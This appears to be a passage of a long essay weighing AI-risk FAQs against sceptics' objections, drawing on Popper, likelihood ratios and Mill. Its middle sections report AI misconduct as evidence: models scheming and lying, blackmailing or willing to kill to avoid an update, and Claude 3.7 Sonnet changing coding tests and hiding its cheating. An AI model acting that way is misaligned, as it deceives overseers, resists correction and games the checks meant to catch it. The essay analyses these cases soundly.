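PauseAI's appeal to AI drives theory assumes what Grace questions, which is that AI systems will pursue goals rationally. According to the theory, almost any goal gives a system reason to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody has to program these drives in, because they follow from the assumption that the system is "behaving rationally with respect to some goal". A weak pseudo-agent that tidies houses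 can't tidy once somebody switches it off, but it has no tendency to avoid shutdown for that reason. To answer Grace, PauseAI would need to show that training or the market will produce systems rational enough for the theory to apply.

PauseAI's point about misuse is true, but it concerns a different danger. Its examples of power-seeking are more relevant. One example would refute someone who says AI cannot have goals, but not Grace, who allows for a few systems at least as agentic as people, provided they remain a small part of the economy. She also says that if she is right, training should never have produced an agent unexpectedly, so a series of well-documented cases would count against her. An FAQ author could use such cases to reply properly, showing how often the behaviour occurs and how far the systems go.

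The entry on human values has a similar gap. The sceptics PauseAI describes expect good values to emerge as AI gets smarter, and compare AI to friendly domestic animals. PauseAI replies that nothing guarantees this without a concerted effort. Grace assumes that developers do make the effort, and asks how large the remaining error would be. AI has learned from examples what human faces look like, and hardly ever produces one without a nose. If it learned human values as accurately, she suggests, the result might be close enough. She adds that a system could also pretend to have learned them, and then the error might be enormous. PauseAI's reply is compatible with both possibilities.

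PauseAI concludes that the sceptical arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning" and fail to appreciate how hard alignment is. This completes a weak man by moving from the arguments refuted to the opposition as a whole. PauseAI does qualify its verdict by calling for more nuanced debate and saying only that it "seems unwise" to dismiss the risk outright. Grace doesn't dismiss it either. She considers existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. PauseAI's page doesn't mention this position.

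Some of the narrowing happened before PauseAI began. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) ends by suggesting interventions that might reduce scepticism, especially among AI researchers. The 2023 survey sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for sound objections. It does include an objection related to Grace's argument, that people have little incentive to design machines to be self-sufficient. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that this may change as machines grow more sophisticated and develop "emergent drives". PauseAI's summary includes the emergent drives but omits the objection about incentives.

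### A reader who stopped reading

A simple objection can also put off readers who don't hold it. Lyle Cantor's essay *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*, one of the texts in Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment, used the same technique, though it wasn't an FAQ. After describing an AI that turns the world into paperclips, Cantor supposed the reader would find this silly, because an AI that clever would surely realise that paperclips are a waste of resources. He then asked, "But why do you think that?"

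Rebecca Friedman wrote in the comments on Slate Star Codex that she had stopped reading at this point. Her immediate response had been, "I'm not five years old; of course I don't think that." She had grown up on science fiction and took it for granted that an alien mind need not reason like a human one. She recognised that many people probably do react as Cantor described and that he had meant no insult, but she still felt patronised.

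Cantor replied that he had expected the vast majority of readers to doubt that a highly intelligent AI could have a stupid goal, and that he considered this doubt the main obstacle to persuading people. He made a claim, raised the most common first objection, answered it, and moved on to the next claim. He granted that telling readers what they were thinking "may have been anti-persuasive", though he suspected it might work better on people who were thinking it. He called the practice "probably a habit worth breaking".

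Only about two percent of the blog's readers had never heard of the debate about AI risk, so Cantor was answering a beginner's objection for an audience of mostly non-beginners. The FAQ format avoids part of this problem because readers can skip objections they don't share. Several commenters preferred Alexander's FAQ to the other texts, and one said friends had liked how it addressed newcomers' concerns.

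But Friedman also took the simple objection as a sign of how little Cantor expected of his readers. Someone who shares Grace's doubts and finds only "AI cannot have goals" answered in a list of rebuttals may similarly conclude that the publisher has never come across a stronger objection.

### What sceptics say when somebody asks them

FAQ authors can reply that an FAQ should answer the questions people frequently ask, including the simple ones. Many people wonder why nobody could just unplug a dangerous computer, and few have heard of pseudo-agents.

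Interviews with sceptics partly support this. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All of them doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction or thought the movement overrated AI safety. About 90% had spent at least ten hours on the subject, and a quarter worked professionally with AI. Some still raised very simple objections. One thought it "quite easy" to stop an AI from gathering resources by defining its goal properly, and another said that an AI is "just matching patterns from input to output".

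Trötzmüller found that some sceptics had well-reasoned arguments, while others didn't know that their points had been convincingly refuted elsewhere. An FAQ is well suited to the second group.

The interviews also show that one simple question can cover quite different arguments. Under the heading "Just switch it off", Trötzmüller reports a claim that modern security is good enough to keep a machine from preventing its own shutdown, as well as an argument about training. The sceptic who made the training argument said that an AI will resist shutdown only if it has learned that shutdown is bad for its goal. If developers don't count the training runs in which somebody turns the system off, the argument goes, it never gets a lower score for being off and so never learns to avoid it. When pressed, the sceptic agreed that an AI could carry out a plan with several steps, but denied that staying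 switched on could be one of them under anything like current methods.

That argument may well be wrong. Modern systems, for instance, learn from human writing, which contains many stories about machines that resist shutdown. But an FAQ author who replies that a superintelligence would outwit its guards has answered only the claim about security. Both sceptics might type the same words into a search box, so an author can't tell from the number of questions which objection people have in mind.

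The interviews also do not show how common each kind of sceptic is. Trötzmüller recruited people through Reddit, Facebook and Slack, did not count how often each argument came up, and warned against treating the sample as representative. One commenter suggested that anyone looking for good arguments should interview people with more exposure to the subject. Trötzmüller, who already believed the risk was substantial, found only a few of the arguments convincing and did not meaningfully change position.

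He proposed modelling better material on Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about climate change at several levels of difficulty. In principle, this would let an author answer both the stranger at the party and the researcher. Another commenter objected that the site exists to rebut misinformation on a question where scientists largely agree. The commenter asked whether experts agreed as much about AI and whether anyone had thoroughly refuted the strongest sceptical arguments. If not, the commenter thought, that work should come first. In *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller (2023) later announced an interactive guide that drew on the 22 interviews and on Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers.

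### Rebuilding an objection before judging it

An author can also turn a popular objection into a proper argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) do this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* for three objections they found mainly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces. They write each one as numbered premises and a conclusion, then examine the premises.

One of the three is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Popular versions can be as short as the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on doomsday computers: "don't build one". The rebuilt version lists points at which people could intervene. They could decide not to build a superintelligence, keep control of the energy and chips it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, deny the AI access to weapons, or shut it down.

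Swoboda and colleagues consider the later opportunities unpromising, because a system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could get round them. They find the first more promising, but only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They doubt that people can do either, and note that no leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for. They also observe that the call for a pause applied the sceptics' own principle. An FAQ author who answered only the suggestion to unplug the machine would miss this common ground.

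Swoboda and colleagues consider another objection, that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice, so it is enough to work on those failings. They suggest a counterexample in which separate researchers each act sensibly but their discoveries are dangerous in combination. They then let the sceptic reply that combining discoveries without thinking about the risks is itself a human failing. They respond that if every technological disaster counts as a human failing, the claim becomes trivially true and no longer helps anyone decide what to work on. PauseAI's entries, by contrast, all stop after the first reply.

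Rebuilding an argument doesn't always make it stronger. The third objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In the rebuilt version, the first premise is that such talk has four effects: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians doing the same with legislation. As written, the premise is false if any one of these effects is absent, although a critic might need only one to show that some distraction occurs. Swoboda and colleagues largely make up for this by asking of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They find the objection mostly unsupported but concede that there could be some distraction.

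One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. A sceptic who suspects bias can point to the premise that seems unfair and propose a better one, as the paper invites people to do. Swoboda and colleagues chose the objections for their popularity, say there are others, and don't claim to capture exactly what any particular critic believes. Their verdict applies only to the three arguments in the paper, which don't include Grace's.

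### When the common version is enough

Philosophy teachers have a similar problem. In *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), Brian Ribeiro considers whether they commit the fallacy by choosing relatively weak opponents to criticise. Aikin and Casey defend some of these choices. They discuss an example, *Don't Feed The Trolls*, in which Brad says he has heard many arguments against gay marriage. Angelina brings up a particularly bad one, from a blogger who feared that nothing would then stop him from marrying his box turtle. Aikin and Casey see no fallacy, because she doesn't suggest that this is the best her opponents can do. A bad argument may have many adherents, and dealing with it leaves more room for the others. Answering a bad argument becomes a fallacy when the speaker uses it to end a discussion early or to make opponents look incompetent.

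By that standard, an FAQ author may answer "Can't we just unplug it?" in three sentences for someone who wants to know only that. Always improving the question first would create other problems. Aikin and Casey call this "iron manning" and warn that it can take up time needed for other issues and make critics of the original claim look as though they had attacked a straw man. An essay on weak pseudo-agents would also fail to answer someone who asks about the plug.

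The same three sentences mislead when the author presents them as a reply to sceptics in general. A supporter who has memorised PauseAI's entry on goals and then meets an engineer with Grace's doubts will probably mistake those doubts for the objection in the entry and give the entry's reply. The engineer will have good reason to think the supporter wasn't listening.

PauseAI could fix the entry without making it much longer. It could keep the current reply for people who think AI can never have goals, then add that Grace asks a harder question: how single-mindedly will useful systems pursue their goals? PauseAI would then have to answer her or admit that it cannot yet.

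## The charge that the replies leave nothing that could refute the thesis

Katja Grace told her opponents that well-documented cases of training unexpectedly producing an agent would count against her argument. Critics say that defenders of the risk thesis rarely specify what would count against theirs. Defenders reply that a chatbot's good behaviour proves little but count bad behaviour in their favour, and the thesis can't be tested if they can fit every result to it.

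In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called the belief that AI will kill everyone non-scientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. He wrote that these questions mostly went unanswered, except by people telling him he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue the point at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs with AI, so they would lose money if governments did what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but readers can judge the argument for themselves.

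### Good behaviour and bad behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose theory the critics attack, argue that the methods companies now use to train AI produce systems whose motives match their makers' wishes only under ordinary conditions. A superintelligence with such motives, they argue, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution, which in effect selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream and invented birth control.

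Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory of how training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no testable consequences for any system that exists before the catastrophe. In the book's chapter on why AI would have bad motives, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research on real systems.

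They found more in the IABIED supplement. In MIRI's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, the answer begins by granting that AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. MIRI argues that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both behave this way in ordinary use, so one has to look at unusual cases. It lists six:

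- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, lied about its goals and tried to write self-propagating malware.
- In an Anthropic test, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots fed users' delusions.

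MIRI concludes that the cases look just like what its "alien drives" theory predicts. On the same page, it calls language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies have repeatedly trained them to say they are friendly.

Barnett and colleagues consider this a double standard. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never appeared in its training data, and "we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". They compare MIRI's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many possible motives for sharing food are not generous, but nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

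The comparison with a colleague who hands out cookies leaves out training, in which an AI is rewarded millions of times for the desired behavior and altered after every failure. An AI's assurance that it is friendly is more like a job applicant's claim to be hard-working, which carries little weight because lazy applicants say it too. The essay's argument about conduct is stronger, because an employer learns much more from watching someone work for years than from an interview, and people have now watched AI systems do a great deal of work.

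### What Popper asked of a theory

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this test because one black swan would refute it, while "Somewhere there is a black swan" fails because nobody can search everywhere. Popper did not think that a claim outside science had to be false, or even meaningless.

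In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper contrasted Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount, and astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount. Adler's followers could explain why a man would push a child into the water to drown it, and also why a man would die trying to save the child. Popper considered this ability to explain either case a weakness of the theory, though Adler's followers considered it a strength.

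Popper described two ways for a theory to escape refutation. Astrologers make their prophecies so vague that hardly anything could contradict them. Marx, in Popper's view, made testable predictions, and when they failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence. Popper said that such an ad hoc rescue is always possible, but that it lowers or destroys the theory's scientific standing.

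Popper allowed a theory to be repaired with new assumptions if they made it easier to test. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin looked there in 1846 and found Neptune. If they had found nothing, the evidence against Newton's theory would have been stronger than before.

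Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of either reinterpreting old claims or having made them too vague to be proven wrong, and say it makes no difference which. It matters to their own case, because they also argue that friendly chatbots are evidence against the theory, and nothing can be evidence against a theory that no observation could contradict. Their best argument is therefore that Yudkowsky and Soares made a prediction, it failed, and they now deny having made it, which is the charge Popper made against Marxists. To show this, the essay would need to quote something Yudkowsky and Soares wrote before modern chatbots that implied today's AI would be hard to make friendly, but it quotes only the book and the supplement.

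Popper's distinction also separates two of MIRI's claims about evidence. The first is that an AI's real drives show up in "strange and high-pressure environments". Like Le Verrier's prediction of a new planet, it tells researchers where to look, and years of careful looking without result would count against the theory. The second is that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, perhaps because AIs will have modified themselves or been replaced by a new kind of AI by then. That could well be true, but it protects the theory from any findings about current systems.

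### How much each observation should count

Popper's test determines only whether a thesis is falsifiable. A likelihood ratio can show how strongly an observation counts for or against the thesis, and whether MIRI is justified in treating good and bad behaviour differently as evidence.

Suppose the thesis is that training gives AIs strange drives, and the rival is that training makes them reliably nice. Researchers put a model in a difficult situation and see what it does. Say that the model behaves well with probability 0.9 if the thesis is true and 0.99 if the rival is true. Then:

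good behaviour: 0.9 / 0.99 = 0.91

bad behaviour: 0.1 / 0.01 = 10

If one good result barely counts against the thesis and one bad result favours it ten to one, a reader who began at 50% would drop to about 48% after the good result or rise to 91% after the bad one. So a person can consistently call friendly behaviour weak evidence and misbehaviour strong evidence. These numbers are invented to spell out what MIRI seems to have in mind.

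The same reader cannot say that good behaviour is no evidence. If a bad result would have raised the probability of the thesis, a good result must lower that probability a little, and many small reductions add up. Twenty-four independent good results have a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.1, enough to cancel one bad result.

Over a long series of tests, the rate of misbehaviour determines which view the evidence favours. If a model misbehaves in one test out of 100, the series as a whole favours the rival by about 1,250 to one, despite the bad result. Four out of 100 barely changes the odds, and ten out of 100 favours the thesis by nearly two million to one. A list of six cases gives no such rate, because it leaves out how many times people looked and found nothing. MIRI does report in a note that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final version of Claude Opus 4, though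 more common than in earlier models.

But the good results add up like this only if they are independent. A million pleasant conversations with one chatbot are not independent, because they all depend on the company having trained it once to be pleasant. If that training had a 0.9 chance of working if the thesis is true and a 0.99 chance if the rival is true, and it settled how every later conversation would go, then the million conversations together have a likelihood ratio of 0.91, the same as one conversation. Results from different models, developers and kinds of test would be much closer to independent. The daily experience of millions of users, which Barnett and colleagues call "direct evidence", is therefore some evidence, but far weaker than it would be if each user's experience were independent.

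MIRI has a similar problem. If there is a fair chance that nothing about current models carries over to superintelligence, then bad results from those models are weaker evidence, just as good results are. A writer who gives friendly chatbots less weight because they are unlike superintelligence has to give MechaHitler less weight too. Suppose there is a one-half chance that nothing carries over, and that if nothing does, a model misbehaves with probability 0.05 whether or not the thesis is true. The probability of a bad result is then 0.075 if the thesis is true and 0.03 if the rival is true, so the ratio falls from 10 to 2.5.

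MIRI's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* has this difficulty in its reply to xAI's plan for an AI that cares about truth. MIRI argues that the way a company trains a young AI has "little bearing" on what the AI will pursue as a superintelligence. It adds that even if training did work, an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free humans are not an efficient means of discovering truths. Giving a second argument in case the first fails is not evasive. But if training a young AI has little bearing on its later aims, it is hard to see why its early misbehaviour should have much bearing on them.

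### Alien drives or human ones

A ratio of 10 to 1 also depends on which rival idea MIRI compares its theory with. MIRI chose the idea that "it's easy to make AIs nice", which the six cases do count against. Barnett and colleagues propose a different rival, that AIs have picked up human drives. They point out that Hitler was a person, and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so in their view every case on the list fits human drives better than alien ones.

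This is a good objection to the label "alien". If human drives make blackmail as likely as alien drives do, a case of blackmail is not evidence for one over the other. But the essay deals only with the numbered list and with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules. Further down the same page, MIRI gives examples that seem much less human: conversations between several models turn into strange gibberish, GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other models find delightful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them.

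A LessWrong user called S.K. added the example of GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. S.K. also observed that Grok became MechaHitler after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, an instruction that would hardly turn an ordinary person into a Nazi. And if AIs do have human drives, S.K. argued, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism. The essay's answer is that most people aren't wildly antisemitic, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs with human morals. This relies on the AIs resembling decent people, which the six cases don't show either.

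According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now attributes the blackmail in the first case primarily to training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If a model blackmails people because it was trained on stories in which machines do so, the probability of the behaviour on a rival theory is higher than 0.01, and the ratio shrinks. MIRI could answer that this is still a drive nobody intended. But unlike a general appeal to human or alien natures, Anthropic's explanation is one that researchers can test by changing the stories and seeing whether the blackmail stops.

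Anthropic had drawn a calmer conclusion from the start. In the safety report for Claude Opus 4, which Belshaw quotes at some length in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, the company acknowledged concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" but found no major new risk, partly because the model lacked "coherent misaligned tendencies". MIRI and Anthropic mostly agree about what the model did but disagree about how likely it would have been to do this without a deeper aim, which they cannot learn from a list of incidents.

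### Slow progress and the dragons

Some readers object that AI may improve slowly, giving people time to fix problems as they appear. MIRI's *What if AI is developed only slowly* replies that slow development would very likely be catastrophic too. "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways," MIRI explains. For all MIRI knows, dangerous AI could arrive in six months, or the field could stall for six years until someone has an insight that takes another six to mature.

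MIRI's argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI capability either. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, MIRI does consider a leap likely. Human brains are laid out much like those of chimpanzees but are three or four times larger, and only humans have been to the moon. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if each produces slightly more. Steady progress on a graph therefore doesn't reassure MIRI.

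Neither fast nor slow progress would count against the thesis. A permanent halt to progress would refute the forecast that AI is on course to kill everyone, but not the claim in the book's title, which is only about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence.

The supplement's best-known reply on this point, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, is an analogy with dragons. If people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, the speed at which the dragons grew up would not matter much, because the adults would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues rightly object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow-growing ones would be easier to make safe. The analogy makes the claim vivid, but extra time matters only if people can use it, and a story in which they fail to use it gives no reason to think they can't.

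The book does give a reason, which is that engineers can learn from their mistakes only until AI is strong enough to kill everyone. After that, one mistake is fatal, so methods that they could test only on weak systems must work on strong ones the first time. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. They argue that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe problems and correct them. They add that this has already worked for OpenAI, whose models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

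S.K. answers with AI 2027, a forecast written as a story in which a company improves one model after another and nobody notices that an intermediate version has developed the wrong goals. S.K. is defending the book against a complaint about fictional evidence, so another piece of fiction doesn't help much. But the story does illustrate that iteration depends on engineers noticing the faults they need to fix. They noticed and fixed many between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but we can't tell from that record how many they missed.

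In a passage that S.K. quotes, Yudkowsky gave AI companies "a decent chance" of eventually getting AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If the companies succeed, his forecast will have been right. But he has also said in advance that he would regard the success as cosmetic, so it would not change his mind about the underlying weirdness.

### Testing a thesis against its rival

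Defenders of the thesis can also question how critics use the word "unfalsifiable". Evidence tests one view against another. Suppose one person expects AI to stay friendly until it is strong enough to win and then turn on people, while another expects it to stay friendly for good. Until the turn comes, both expect the same observations, so each friendly conversation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two views. The second person therefore cannot dismiss the first view as untestable and consider their own well tested. If being untestable made a view false, both would be false, but one of them must be true if AI becomes strong enough to win.

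Under Popper's strict definition, the two views are not quite equally falsifiable. No number of years without a catastrophe can refute "AI will one day kill everyone", just as no number of white swans can refute the claim that a black swan exists somewhere. A single event would refute "AI will never kill everyone", but nobody would survive to report it. This difference is of little use to anyone who wants to know beforehand which view is correct.

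The symmetry also doesn't support confidence in the thesis. When two views predict the same observations, people have to rely on how probable each seemed beforehand and on the arguments for it. That might justify putting the risk at 5% or 20% and taking it seriously. MIRI's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty, but also calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. If observations of current AI can't justify that confidence, nearly all of it has to come from the theoretical arguments, and any gap in them matters more.

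The thesis has also had rivals that made different predictions. For years, many sceptics doubted that machines would become generally capable or ever pursue goals, while believers in the thesis said they would. Events have since gone against those sceptics, and the believers deserve credit for that. But this success doesn't help them against Barnett and colleagues, who take capable AI for granted and founded a company on that assumption. Correctly predicting that capable AI would be built doesn't show that it will be disastrous.

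Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or predict that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly. In reply to this passage, S.K. says only that nobody knows a goal one could safely give a superintelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's forecasting record.

MIRI's most direct reply to the demand for earlier predictions is its distinction between endpoints and pathways, which is sometimes right. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within the hour. Physicists know this because they have observed vast numbers of similar atoms, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. A theory that predicts an endpoint also usually implies something about the path to it. An astronomer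 who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can say where it will be next month. MIRI does not have to predict the date of the next breakthrough, but it is reasonable to ask what its theory of training implies for the next few models.

Yudkowsky had replied to demands for data before the essay appeared. In his dialogue *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), the spokesman for a Ponzi scheme tells doubters that every investor so far has received the promised return. He says that he has evidence, while they have only a theory that the scheme will collapse. The example is good because honest funds and Ponzi schemes both pay out at first, and investors can't tell them apart by waiting for more payments. But doubters of a Ponzi scheme can also point to earlier schemes that collapsed and ask to see the accounts. For AI, there are no earlier cases, and the nearest thing to the accounts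 is research into what goes on inside a model. MIRI says that no human has "all that much insight" into that.

A claim can be hard to test and still be true. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an article in New Scientist, argues that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system will kill everyone, and that people often dismiss the concern for this reason. In its example, many people might choose to run a system with a 99% chance of making them enormously rich, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everybody.

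Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they used what they knew about nuclear reactions and radiation to calculate how fast the burning air would lose energy, and concluded that the fire could not sustain itself. Much of the physics behind that conclusion could be tested. Researchers can similarly test parts of the AI risk thesis, such as whether training produces goals that nobody intended and whether models act differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching. But they lack a theory that would let them extrapolate from those results to a superintelligence as reliably as the physicists extrapolated from laboratory results to the atmosphere.

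### Whether anybody has caught an AI plotting

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. This was a demanding standard. By then, AI companies and their users had already caught models doing many less extreme things.

Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which MIRI quotes in a note, that the model "occasionally" passed coding tests without solving the problem. Most often its code returned the answers the tests expected, but sometimes the model changed the tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then went back to cheating where it was harder to spot. Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it fairly readily took part in sabotage and deception when its instructions invited such reasoning. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for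 the final version but believed, based on similar scenarios, that it behaved roughly like other models in use.

Neither case amounts to a plot to kill everyone, so the essay's sentence is still literally true. But it is less reassuring if cheating moves to where it is harder to spot, because the absence of a caught plot is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have caught one. If monitors detect one covert act in ten, each act has a 0.9 chance of going unreported, and silence is the same weak evidence as good behaviour in the earlier calculation. How much people catch also depends on who is looking. In 2025, MIRI said Claude was prominent among its examples because other companies "barely bother to check".

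Each side can find support in these cases. A defender of the thesis will point out that one model hid its capabilities and another altered the tests it was meant to pass. Barnett and colleagues could answer that they had already called risks with precedents in existing systems the most plausible, and had given this kind of cheating as an example. They could add that testers caught the worst behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4 rather than the final one, and that iteration depends on catching problems early. A defender would then ask what problems the testers missed.

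Judging between the two sides would be easier if either had said beforehand what such cases would show. MIRI's page tells readers to look for odd behaviour under pressure and gives examples that people already knew about. But it doesn't say how often a theory of alien drives predicts such behaviour, or how little of it would count against the theory. The essay calls harmful behaviour "rare" without saying how frequent it could be and still count as rare. Barnett and colleagues did name one observation that would support the thesis, an AI caught plotting to kill everyone. But S.K. points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying yet. On that view, one would expect no such plots from current AIs whether the thesis is true or false.

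## The charge that an answer to every doubt produces dogma

Critics say that even if the replies in an FAQ are fair, people who have an answer to every doubt end up reciting the risk thesis instead of thinking about it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic version of this complaint in 1859, about beliefs in general. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that if nobody contests a widely held opinion, then however true it is, people will come to hold it "as a dead dogma, not a living truth".

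### Objections heard from one's own teachers

Mill considers the objection that people can learn the grounds of their opinions without opponents, as pupils learn geometry by working through the proofs. He answers that geometry is a special case, because all the argument is on one side. On a disputed question, people have to weigh two sets of reasons, so someone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." In politics or religion, he reckons that three quarters of the case for any opinion consists in disposing of whatever seems to favour its rivals.

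Mill says that people should be able to defend their important beliefs against at least the common objections, which an FAQ could help them do. But he adds that it isn't enough for people to learn those objections from their own teachers, who choose the wording and supply the rebuttals. He thinks they must hear an objection from someone who believes it and argues for it as hard as possible. Otherwise they never feel how strong the difficulty is, and so never really grasp the answer. Mill thought 99 in 100 educated people were in this position, including many who could argue fluently.

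This closely describes an AI risk FAQ. PauseAI, for instance, writes both the sceptic's objection and the refutation, and a supporter who learns the two together may argue fluently without ever having felt the objection's force. Mill also thought that the weakest part of anyone's case is the reply to opponents, and such FAQs consist entirely of these replies.

An FAQ author could answer that most people have no time for all this, and that it is enough if some expert can deal with each objection. Mill considers this defence and replies that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to show that it isn't. He compares the arrangement to the Catholic Church of his day, which let trusted clergy read heretical books to refute them but kept the books from ordinary believers. A supporter who learns only an FAQ's replies is in much the same position as those believers,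 but is free to read the critics, and some FAQs link to them.

Mill wants people to thank their opponents and listen to them. If a view has no opponents, he wants teachers to find "some contrivance" that makes the difficulties as vivid as if an eager opponent were pressing them. His examples are Socrates, whose questions showed people that they didn't understand their own opinions, and the disputations of medieval universities, in which a student had to defend one view and refute the other. By this standard, readers may benefit more from the argument in the comments under an FAQ than from the FAQ itself.

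Mill's theory also gives a reason to doubt the charge. He thought that believers grasp a creed most vividly while it is still struggling for acceptance, and that members of a sect keep a livelier sense of their distinctive doctrines partly because they have to defend them so often. In his view, teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post" only once they have no opponents left. The risk thesis still has many opponents, so if Mill is right, it should become dogma first among people who rarely meet them, such as colleagues in an office where everyone already agrees.

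### What ten answered objections add up to

FAQ authors answer objections one at a time, which can hide the objections' combined weight. A good reply often removes most but not all of an objection's force. Suppose a reader gives the risk thesis a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and then reads ten independent objections with their replies. Suppose also that each objection still counts slightly against the thesis after its reply, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8.

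The first objection lowers the odds to 3.2 to 1, or 76%. The reader could fairly say that the reply had dealt with it. But after all ten, the odds are:

4 × 0.8¹⁰ = 4 × 0.107 = 0.43

That is a probability of about 30%, so the reader should now consider the thesis more likely false than true, although no single objection lowered the probability much. Someone who ignores the small doubt left by each objection will still put the probability at 80%.

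Yudkowsky has warned his own readers about a worse mistake, which is counting the same reasons again each time a new objection comes up. A person with three reasons for a belief hears an objection, decides that three reasons outweigh one, and keeps the belief. They then use the same three reasons against the next objection. After doing this enough times, they may feel surer than when they started, although they have learned nothing new in the belief's favour and every sound objection should have lowered their confidence a little. An FAQ makes this mistake easier if its replies keep returning to one consideration, such as the lack of any reliable way to control an AI's goals.

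The result depends heavily on how much of each objection remains after it is answered. If the ratio is 0.95 instead of 0.8, ten objections lower the reader's belief only from 80% to 71%, and an objection that rests on a plain mistake shouldn't lower it at all.

Objections are also seldom independent. "We would notice the danger," "engineers would fix it" and "governments would step in" all assume that people can recognise a dangerous system in time, so undermining that assumption weakens all three. If the ten objections amounted to only three independent points, each with a ratio of 0.8, the reader would end at 67% rather than 30%.

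The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Ten independent reasons for the thesis, each with a weak likelihood ratio of 1.25, should raise a doubter's belief from 20% to 70%. A sceptic who calls each reason inconclusive and stays at 20% makes the same mistake that critics see in FAQ readers.

### Replies that depend on one another

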